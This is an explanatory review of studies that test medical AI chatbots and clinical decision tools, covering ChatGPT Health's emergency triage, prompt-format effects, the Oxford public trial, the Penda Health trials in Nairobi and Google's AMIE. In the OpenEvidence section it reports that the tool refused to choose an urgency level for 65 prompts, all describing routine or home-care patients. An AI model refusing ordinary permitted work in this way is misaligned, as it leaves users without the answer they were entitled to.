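OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for consumers, on 7 January 2026. Two to four days later, a team at the Mount Sinai hospital group in New York tested it for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). According to their log, it ran on GPT-5 mini.

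They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with test results and vital signs and one without. They made 16 variants of each version by changing the patient's race and gender, adding an obstacle to getting care, or adding a remark that might sway the chatbot's judgement. This gave 960 prompts (30 × 2 × 16). For each prompt, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four options: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

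Half of the prompts had a single correct level. The table shows the results for those 480.

| Correct advice | Answers | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| Doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The widely reported finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged about half of emergencies comes from the last row, where 33 of 64 answers were wrong. The 64 answers cover only two scenarios: a 36-year-old having an asthma attack and a 23-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

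In several of its wrong answers, ChatGPT Health pointed out the danger but still advised waiting. For example, it correctly identified early ketoacidosis and warned that the condition "can progress", then recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

After a peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook ones: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. Adding these to the original 64 answers lowers the under-triage rate from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). Neither figure estimates what share of real emergencies ChatGPT Health would miss, because the rate depends on how many subtle and obvious emergencies the researchers include.

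Results also depend on which urgency levels count as correct. In 12 other scenarios, including suspected appendicitis and bleeding in the gut, the team accepted either of the two most urgent levels. Advice to see a doctor within 48 hours counted as correct in those scenarios but as a missed emergency for the asthma attack.

The same reviewer pointed out that most of the 16 variations barely affected the answers, so the study's 960 answers were not 960 independent tests. The emergency figure is closer to a result from four vignettes than from 64 separate patients. ChatGPT Health missed the emergency in 0%, 31%, 81% and 94% of its answers to those four vignettes.

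### Suicide alerts and stated confidence

Ramaswamy and colleagues also checked whether ChatGPT Health displayed an alert directing users to crisis services when they mentioned suicidal thoughts. They used seven scenarios, again with and without test results, and the alert appeared in 41 of 224 answers (18%).

The alerts had little relation to the risk. In three scenarios the patient had thought of a method of suicide, and the alert appeared in 16 of 96 answers. All 16 were about the same patient, and the prompts for them left out laboratory values and vital signs. When the prompt included those results, the alert never appeared for that patient. But it appeared in 23 of 32 answers to a patient who had not identified a method.

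The written advice may still be adequate when the alert is missing. Of the prompts with one correct level of urgency, 64 concerned depression with suicidal thoughts or a first episode of psychosis, and ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough for only one of them. Still, an alert that depends on whether someone mentions their blood results is unreliable. This finding is more worrying than the asthma result because it does not depend on a disputed line between two levels of urgency.

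ChatGPT Health was almost as confident when its advice was wrong (76.1% on average) as when it was correct (79.3%), and the difference was no longer significant when the researchers compared answers to the same vignette. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of their answers, including all 23 that under-triaged an emergency.

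### The same test on OpenEvidence

*OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenEvidence on the same 960 prompts. Two members of the team had also worked on the Mount Sinai study. OpenEvidence under-triaged emergencies in 8 of 64 answers (12.5%). It over-triaged 68.0% of the cases suited to home care, slightly more than ChatGPT Health's 64.8%.

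OpenEvidence refused to choose a level for 65 of the 960 prompts. All 65 described patients who needed only home care or a routine appointment, and none included test results. On prompts with one correct level, it gave 449 answers, and 71.3% were right. If its 31 refusals on these prompts count as wrong, its accuracy is 66.7%, compared with 66.2% for ChatGPT Health. By that measure, the two products were about equally accurate, but one missed about four times as many emergencies as the other.

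Test results also affected the two products differently. Of the 32 emergency prompts that included test results, OpenEvidence missed none and ChatGPT Health missed 18. The difference is large, but it comes from only two patients. The researchers also tested the products at different times, and OpenEvidence is meant for clinicians, who can supply the test results and question the advice.

Under-triage and over-triage need to be reported together because a chatbot can always reduce one by increasing the other. Suppose 1,000 people ask for advice, of whom 10 have an emergency and 500 need only home care. The table applies the rates from the two studies to these people and adds two useless chatbots, each of which gives everyone the same advice.

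| | Emergencies missed, out of 10 | Home-care cases over-triaged, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 5 | 324 |
| OpenEvidence | 1 | 340 |
| Always "emergency" | 0 | 500 |
| Always "stay at home" | 10 | 0 |

The third chatbot's maker could truthfully advertise that it never misses an emergency, but it would also send many people with colds to the emergency department. OpenEvidence catches four more emergencies than ChatGPT Health and makes 16 more unnecessary referrals. That trade-off looks worthwhile, but it is hard to judge because over-triage in these studies could mean anything from a routine appointment to a trip to the emergency department, and these have very different consequences.

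Averaging the errors can hide them, because levels set too low cancel out levels set too high. In the study of psychiatric triage, the four levels are numbered 1 to 4, and the error is the chatbot's level minus the correct one. If a chatbot puts two emergencies one level too low and two home-care cases one level too high, its average error is zero. The study therefore also reports the average size of the errors regardless of direction, which would be 1 in this example.

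### Did the prompt or the cases drive the result?

An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, that the Mount Sinai study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that the company continually updates the model. The first point is fair, because Ramaswamy and colleagues instructed ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, choose a single letter and not ask questions. They told the reviewers that they had not tried any other prompt.

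In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the prompt mattered. They gave one variant of each of the 60 vignettes to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was not available in Australia, where they work.

The researchers changed the wording of the vignettes and the form of the answers separately. A language model rewrote each vignette as a patient might, without adding or removing facts, and a physician checked the rewrites. When the models answered in free text, two model graders assigned the advice to one of the four levels.

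| Wording | Form of answer | Correct on all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The prompt format had little effect on overall accuracy but a large effect on the rate of missed emergencies. That rate was lowest with the exam-style prompt and highest with the most natural one, which does not support OpenAI's objection.

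A typical answer about ketoacidosis advised the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, get medical help that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not take them. The graders had to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they recorded this answer as "within 24–48 hours". The 50% therefore does not mean that the models told half of the patients to wait two days. When the models had to answer the same message by choosing a letter, they chose the emergency department every time. They may also have given different advice in the two formats, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of the scoring.

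In an earlier experiment with an asthma case of their own, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in only 4 of 25 answers when it had to reply with a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could write freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25, and two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats. In the first version of the paper, the team concluded that natural conversation largely fixed the problem, but they withdrew that conclusion after repeating the test on the original vignettes.

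The choice of cases explains more of the headline figure. With the original prompt, the six models missed no cases of ketoacidosis, and all eight errors came from the asthma case without test results. The physician who checked the gradings did not think the emergency department was the only acceptable advice for that patient, who could still speak in full sentences. That is one physician's opinion against three at Mount Sinai who relied on published guidelines, but it shows that the 52% depends heavily on a debatable case.

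Neither explanation fully accounts for ChatGPT Health's result. When the asthma vignette included test results, the six models chose the emergency department in all 12 answers to the original prompt, while ChatGPT Health did so in only 3 of 16. The case and the prompt format were the same, so the difference probably comes from the product, which apparently used a smaller model. But this result covers only one patient and an old version, and OpenAI has released several newer models since January.

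Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their error rates are probably a lower bound, because real users give less complete information than a vignette does. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes an Oxford-led trial in which accuracy dropped sharply when people supplied the information themselves. But in ordinary use a chatbot can ask for missing information, and 37% of the free-text answers in the Australian study included at least one question. A fairer test would give the chatbot scripted replies to its questions and score its final advice, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend.

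### Subtracting one test score from another

*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, by Gong, Bang and colleagues, reviewed 39 medical benchmarks from a search that ended in August 2025. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on knowledge exams, 45% to 69% on tests of clinical practice and 40% to 50% on safety tasks. The reviewers concluded that exam scores are a misleading guide to whether a model is ready for clinical use.

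That conclusion is reasonable, but the size of the gap means very little. Ramaswamy and colleagues told peer reviewers that models do 39 to 45 percentage points worse in the real world than on benchmarks. They seem to have subtracted the lowest practice score, 45%, from both ends of the exam range. Using the highest practice score, 69%, would shrink the gap to 15 to 21 points. The practice scores also come from benchmarks, not from real-world care.

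Subtracting a practice score from an exam score makes sense only if a point means the same thing on both tests. The review's three main practice scores come from different kinds of test. DiagnosisArena (46%) uses difficult cases from medical journals, HealthBench (60%) awards points from a rubric, and MedAgentBench (70%) sets tasks based on hospital records. Physicians writing without AI scored 13% on HealthBench, so if the difference between an exam score and a HealthBench score measured a loss of competence, those physicians would have lost far more than the models.

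The distinction between knowledge tests and practice tests is also uncertain. Gong and colleagues classify a set of questions from the Swedish medical licensing exam as a practice test, but similar sets from Spain and Korea as knowledge tests. They reported ranges instead of a combined estimate because the benchmarks used measures too different to pool.

The difference between two scores is much more informative when researchers test the same model on the same cases and change one thing. Johri and colleagues kept the cases and answer options the same, so the 19.3-point fall they found for GPT-4 measures the effect of replacing a vignette with a conversation.

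Even when the same models take each test, differences in their scores are hard to interpret if the tests differ in several ways. Zhao and colleagues reported scores for ten systems on a scale from 0 to 1. The systems scored at least 0.975 on multiple-choice questions about guidelines, 0.292 to 0.658 on written scenarios, and 0.182 to 0.447 on real laboratory reports. They caution that task difficulty cannot explain the whole difference, because the answer format, the rubric and the information supplied also changed.

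Even two scores for "safety" may measure different things. On the laboratory reports, the ten systems in Zhao's study averaged 0.955 for avoiding dangerous errors that physicians had listed in advance, about twice the safety scores in Gong's review. They averaged only 0.160 for recommending the right care. An answer that recommended nothing would presumably avoid most of the listed errors and score high on safety, but in 37% of NOHARM's cases, recommending nothing could cause severe harm.

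## What happens when patients and clinicians use the chatbot?

NOHARM and the triage studies scored the chatbot's answers but did not measure what people did with them. In a commentary on a trial of a chatbot for patients moving from primary to specialist care, Basu (2026) says that evidence from live clinical care is scarce and that the existing trials are narrow.

### A chatbot or the usual methods

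The largest test with members of the public, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), comes from Oxford. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in Britain between August and October 2024.

Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two of ten written scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache. The participant chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named every medical condition they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and a participant's list of conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' combined list.

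The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups used chatbots, one running on GPT-4o, one on Llama 3 and one on Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group. They also tested the three models on the scenarios without participants.

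| | Models alone | People using the models | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% | About 47% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Under 44.2% | No significant difference from chatbot users |

The control group's 47% comes from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, because Bean and colleagues give the result as odds. They found that the control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. The two figures are consistent, since 47% means odds of 47 to 53, or 0.89, and dividing that by 1.76 gives odds of 0.50, or about 34% for the chatbot users.

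People who used a chatbot were worse at working out what might be wrong than people who used a search engine, and no better at deciding where to go for help. About 43% of all responses identified the right level of care, while guessing would have been right 20% of the time. All four groups tended to choose care that was not urgent enough.

Because the researchers assigned people at random, the difference between chatbot users and the control group is good evidence that the chatbots caused it. The gap between 95% and 34% is harder to interpret. One match was enough to count as correct, so longer lists of conditions had more chances to be right, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. If each condition had a 34% chance of being right, independently of the others, a list of one would succeed 34% of the time and a list of seven about 95%. Some of the gap may therefore reflect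 the length of the models' lists. List length cannot explain the much smaller gap for the level of care, where models and participants each gave a single answer.

### Where the information was lost

A chatbot can fail to help a user because the right condition never comes up in the conversation, or because the user doesn't act on it when it does. Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to see how often each happened.

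| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

The models named a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of conversations, far less often than when they were given the full scenario. Participants named one in only about a third of their final answers. Command R+ scored lowest when tested alone and highest in conversation, though the differences between models in conversation were within the margin of error. Its users still listed the fewest relevant conditions.

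To find out why, the researchers read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out facts that the model needed, and the participant added symptoms later in only seven of those. One person with the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about. Other participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which limited what the model was likely to suggest.

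The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o. It told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to get emergency care. The second answer was correct, because the scenario described bleeding around the brain. Only the second participant had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign of such a bleed. Bean and colleagues treat the different answers as inconsistency, but the example shows a participant leaving out a vital fact as well as the model failing to ask for it. Even without that fact, the first participant's symptoms were alarming enough that bed rest was dangerous advice.

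Participants struggled to recognise the right condition when a model suggested it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The control group may have done better because of how health websites present information, though the trial did not test this explanation. A page about gallstones lists the typical symptoms, and readers can check them against their own. A chatbot that receives one vague sentence may offer two or three conditions without explaining how to tell them apart.

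### Simulated users and real ones

Many developers test chatbots with a second model playing the patient, as in CRAFT-MD and the Doctorina study. Bean and colleagues checked how well this works by repeating their experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants. The simulated user read the scenario, consulted one of the three models and answered the same two questions. They ran each combination of model and scenario ten times, for a total of 300 conversations.

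The simulated users did much better than the real ones. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time. They also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or none did.

The simulation made users look better than they were, and it was also a poor guide to which scenarios were difficult. With GPT-4o as the chatbot, if simulated users scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another, real users scored only about 10 points higher. For naming conditions, simulated and real users' scores had no visible relationship. These estimates rest on ten scenarios per model and are imprecise, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

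The trial casts more doubt on some tests with simulated patients than on others. In CRAFT-MD, the chatbot named the diagnosis, so the simulated patient only had to answer questions. In the Oxford experiment, GPT-4o simulated the user and also had to judge the advice, a task to which it brings medical knowledge even when instructed to behave as if it had none.

Scores on exam questions were no better at predicting how well people would do with a model's help. The researchers picked 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the relevant questions correctly while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right.

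### Invented illnesses and old models

Participants in the Oxford trial were not ill. They earned £2.25 for reading about somebody else's symptoms, so they had less reason to persist than a person in pain. But they also had an advantage over real patients, because the scenario described the symptoms clearly in writing. It is hard to know which effect is larger. The scenarios covered common conditions, and the care options were based on the British health service, so results might differ for rare diseases or in other countries.

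The three models are now well out of date. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would also do better. Questions from a newer model before it gives an opinion, such as where the pain is, could recover much of the missing information. They would help less when a user gets three suggestions and cannot tell which one fits.

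No one seems to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models. The closest evidence is in *SymptomAI* (2026), which describes a conversational agent for everyday symptoms that runs on Google's Gemini. Gemini's first five suggestions included the right diagnosis for 91.5% of 50 short vignettes written to test symptom checkers. In 1,228 conversations with members of the public, the figure was 72.6%.

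That 19-point gap suggests newer models also lose accuracy when ordinary people describe their own symptoms. But the cases were different and may have been harder. The figure also measures only what the model suggested, and in the Oxford trial more of the losses came afterwards, when participants decided what to believe.

### Doctors with GPT-4

In two studies from 2024, access to a model helped doctors only a little, even though they are better equipped than patients to judge which facts matter and recognise a bad suggestion. In a randomised trial that Goh and colleagues published in *JAMA Network Open*, GPT-4 did little to improve doctors' diagnoses of written cases, although it scored well on the same cases by itself. Bean and colleagues cite another study in which doctors with a model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

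A made-up example shows how an accurate model can fail to help a doctor. Suppose the doctor, working alone, diagnoses 75 of 100 cases correctly, and the model gets 90 right. Both are right on 70 cases, only the doctor on 5, only the model on 20, and neither on 5.

| What the doctor does when they disagree | Cases right |
|---|---|
| Keeps their own diagnosis | 75 |
| Chooses between the two at random | 82 or 83 |
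| Always accepts the model's | 90 |
| Always recognises which is right | 95 |

The benefit depends on which diagnosis the doctor chooses in the 25 cases where only one of the two is right. A doctor who always keeps their own diagnosis gains nothing from the model, however accurate it is. Always accepting the model's diagnosis gives a better score in this example, but it would be dangerous with a weaker model or on cases unlike those in the test.

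The 2024 trial is now mainly of historical interest, because GPT-4 is obsolete and many doctors have since had years of practice with chatbots. A 2025 trial by Goh and colleagues was more encouraging because it found that GPT-4 improved doctors' decisions about how to manage patients. Both trials used written cases, so neither could show whether a patient would have recovered sooner.

### Fewer errors in the notes at Penda Health

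At Penda Health's network of clinics in Nairobi, most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. In early 2025, Penda introduced AI Consult, a tool built into the electronic medical record. When a clinician completes an important field, such as the diagnosis, the tool sends the notes to GPT-4o. It then shows a green mark for no concerns, a yellow one for optional advice, or a red one for a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

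*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. Without knowing which clinicians had the tool, 108 physicians then read the notes from 5,666 visits and rated four parts of the care from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

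| Kind of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 28% | 19% | 32% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 14 |

The error rates in this table are calculated from the published figures in the last two columns. If the tool prevents one treatment error in every 13.9 visits, it lowers the error rate by 7.2 percentage points (1 ÷ 13.9). Since that is a 12.7% reduction, the rate without the tool was about 57%. "13% fewer treatment errors" could describe a fall from 57% to 49% or one from 1% to 0.87%, which would matter much less. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool would prevent treatment errors in about 29,000 of Penda's 400,000 visits a year. On the same figures, about half of all visits would still include a treatment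 error.

The random assignment makes it likely that the tool caused the higher ratings. But the raters saw only the notes, and the tool led clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note had about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who asked about a cough but did not write it down may have received a lower rating for the same care. Fuller notes could explain some of the improvement in ratings, most obviously in history-taking.

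The raters also agreed poorly about what counted as an error, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29, though random disagreement tends to shrink a difference between groups rather than create one. When GPT-4.1 graded the notes instead, it found a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, while the physicians had found 12.7%. Korom and colleagues suggest that the gap could be because the clinicians, who had also been advised by a language model, may have learned to write notes that such models rate highly.

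The tool needed a lot of support from Penda's managers. In the first month, clinicians often left red warnings unresolved, and the reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3%, which could have been due to chance. Penda then made the tool faster, appointed staff to coach their colleagues, and showed clinicians how their responses to warnings compared with other people's. The results in the table come from the seven weeks after these changes. They measure the combined effect of the tool and the support, so a hospital that switched on similar software without this support should expect a smaller effect.

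Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' reports can also be misleading. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the prescription they wanted.

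OpenAI, whose model was being tested, paid for the study, helped to analyse and report it, and selected the physician raters. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI, and several others worked for Penda. The study needed an independent repeat, although these ties do not make the results wrong and the authors reported the disappointing patient outcomes prominently.

### Did the patients get better?

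A repeat study followed almost immediately in the same clinics, with nearly the same tool but much less involvement from OpenAI. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports the trial, which ran from April to July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

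The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, again running on GPT-4o, and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which meant that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Family physicians judged each case without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool.

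Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. Although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, the odds of failure were 23% lower with it after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial found no significant effect.

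This can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly across clinics, as they were here. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI Consult group and 24 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. The invented figures below show the effect.

| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic X, with sicker patients | 24 of 800 (3.0%) | 8 of 200 (4.0%) |
| Clinic Y, with healthier patients | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 8 of 800 (1.0%) |
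| Both clinics | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic with sicker people. Adjusting for clinic is a reasonable way to correct for this, but with only 196 failures in the trial, neither the adjusted nor the unadjusted result is precise enough to show whether the tool helped.

The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. By the same method, reliably detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.6% would take more than 50,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues put the likely effect between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. They estimate that a trial would need over 100,000 patients to detect an effect on hospital admissions and deaths, which are rarer than treatment failures.

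Clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes. Reviewers of 2,000 visits were also more likely to judge these clinicians' diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), a news item from a research centre involved in the trial, puts this secondary finding in its headline, though its first paragraph adds that patients' short-term outcomes did not change significantly.

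Better decisions did not lead to measurably better health partly because most people at a primary care clinic recover anyway, and partly because clinicians often did not take the advice. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. Unlike in the earlier study, clinicians got no extra incentives to use the tool. The trial is therefore a better guide to ordinary use, but it may understate what the tool could achieve with coaching.

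The panel also judged 4.2% of the warnings at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events, which included six deaths, to the tool. The trial was too small to rule out rare harm.

Reviews of clinical notes are limited because the reviewers never meet the patient. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that avoids this problem. At two clinics in Nigeria, health workers wrote a care plan and could then revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinic examined the same patients and judged both versions without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests checked for common diseases. Health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients and were highly satisfied with the advice. These findings show that the workers used the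 tool, but the physicians' assessments and laboratory tests were needed to judge whether its advice was right.

### AMIE with real patients

AMIE, the Google system that outscored doctors in consultations with actors, has now talked to real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults with urgent care appointments chatted with AMIE up to five days before their visit. AMIE asked about the problem and suggested possible diagnoses, and the clinician received the transcript. A physician watched every conversation by video link, ready to stop it.

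None of the 100 conversations had to be stopped. The supervisor added something three times, for example to explain when the patient should seek emergency care. With only 100 conversations, the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3.6%, or about one in 28. The clinic had also screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints, so the study can't show how AMIE would handle the dangerous cases that ChatGPT Health had trouble with.

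Eight weeks later, three physicians used the medical records to decide on a final diagnosis for each of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. AMIE did well for a system that could not examine anyone. It had listed the final diagnosis first for 56% of the patients, in its top three for 75%, and somewhere in a list of up to seven for 90%.

However, the reference answer was not fully independent of AMIE. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgement, and most of the clinicians had been able to read AMIE's suggestions before the visit. If a clinician adopted one of them, AMIE would be marked right even if the suggestion was wrong. AMIE scored somewhat higher in the cases without a confirming test, as one would expect if this had happened, but those cases may just have been easier.

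Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with the clinicians' own, without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but judged the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had seen the patient and had usually read AMIE's notes, so the comparison was not on equal terms.

The study shows that conversations with AMIE are workable under close supervision and that most patients and clinicians liked them. Google employees designed AMIE and wrote much of the paper. The study had no comparison group of patients who went to their appointments without using AMIE, so it can't show that anyone got a better diagnosis or recovered faster. A trial with a control group would be the natural next step.

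### Results for models that people no longer use

A trial takes months to run, and a journal may take another year to publish the results. The table gives the dates for the four main studies in this section.

| Study | Models | Data collected | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | August to October 2024 | February 2026 |
| Korom and colleagues | GPT-4o | January to April 2025 | July 2025 |
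| Agweyu and colleagues | GPT-4o | April to July 2025 | June 2026 |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Gemini 2.5 Flash | April to November 2025 | March 2026 |

The two journal articles appeared 16 and 11 months after data collection ended, while the two preprints took about three and four months. The model may also have to change during a study. Brodeur and colleagues switched to a faster version of Gemini after 50 patients because the original had become too slow. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, since a warning is of little use once the patient has left for the pharmacy. A more capable but slower model might have done worse there.

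The comparison group also goes out of date. When the Oxford team collected its data, few search results began with an AI summary. A control group searching the web today would probably read one. The same trial would then compare two ways of using AI, so a difference between the groups would not measure the same thing as in the original trial.

Old trials are still informative about the parts of the problem that depend on people. Patients will still leave out symptoms they think are unimportant, and busy clinicians will still dismiss warnings. Researchers could partly check how much this matters with a newer model without running a new trial. Bean and colleagues have published their scenarios and conversations, so anyone could give the participants' opening messages to a current model and count how often it asks for the missing facts. This would be inexpensive, but finding out whether people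 then make better decisions would still require a trial with human participants.
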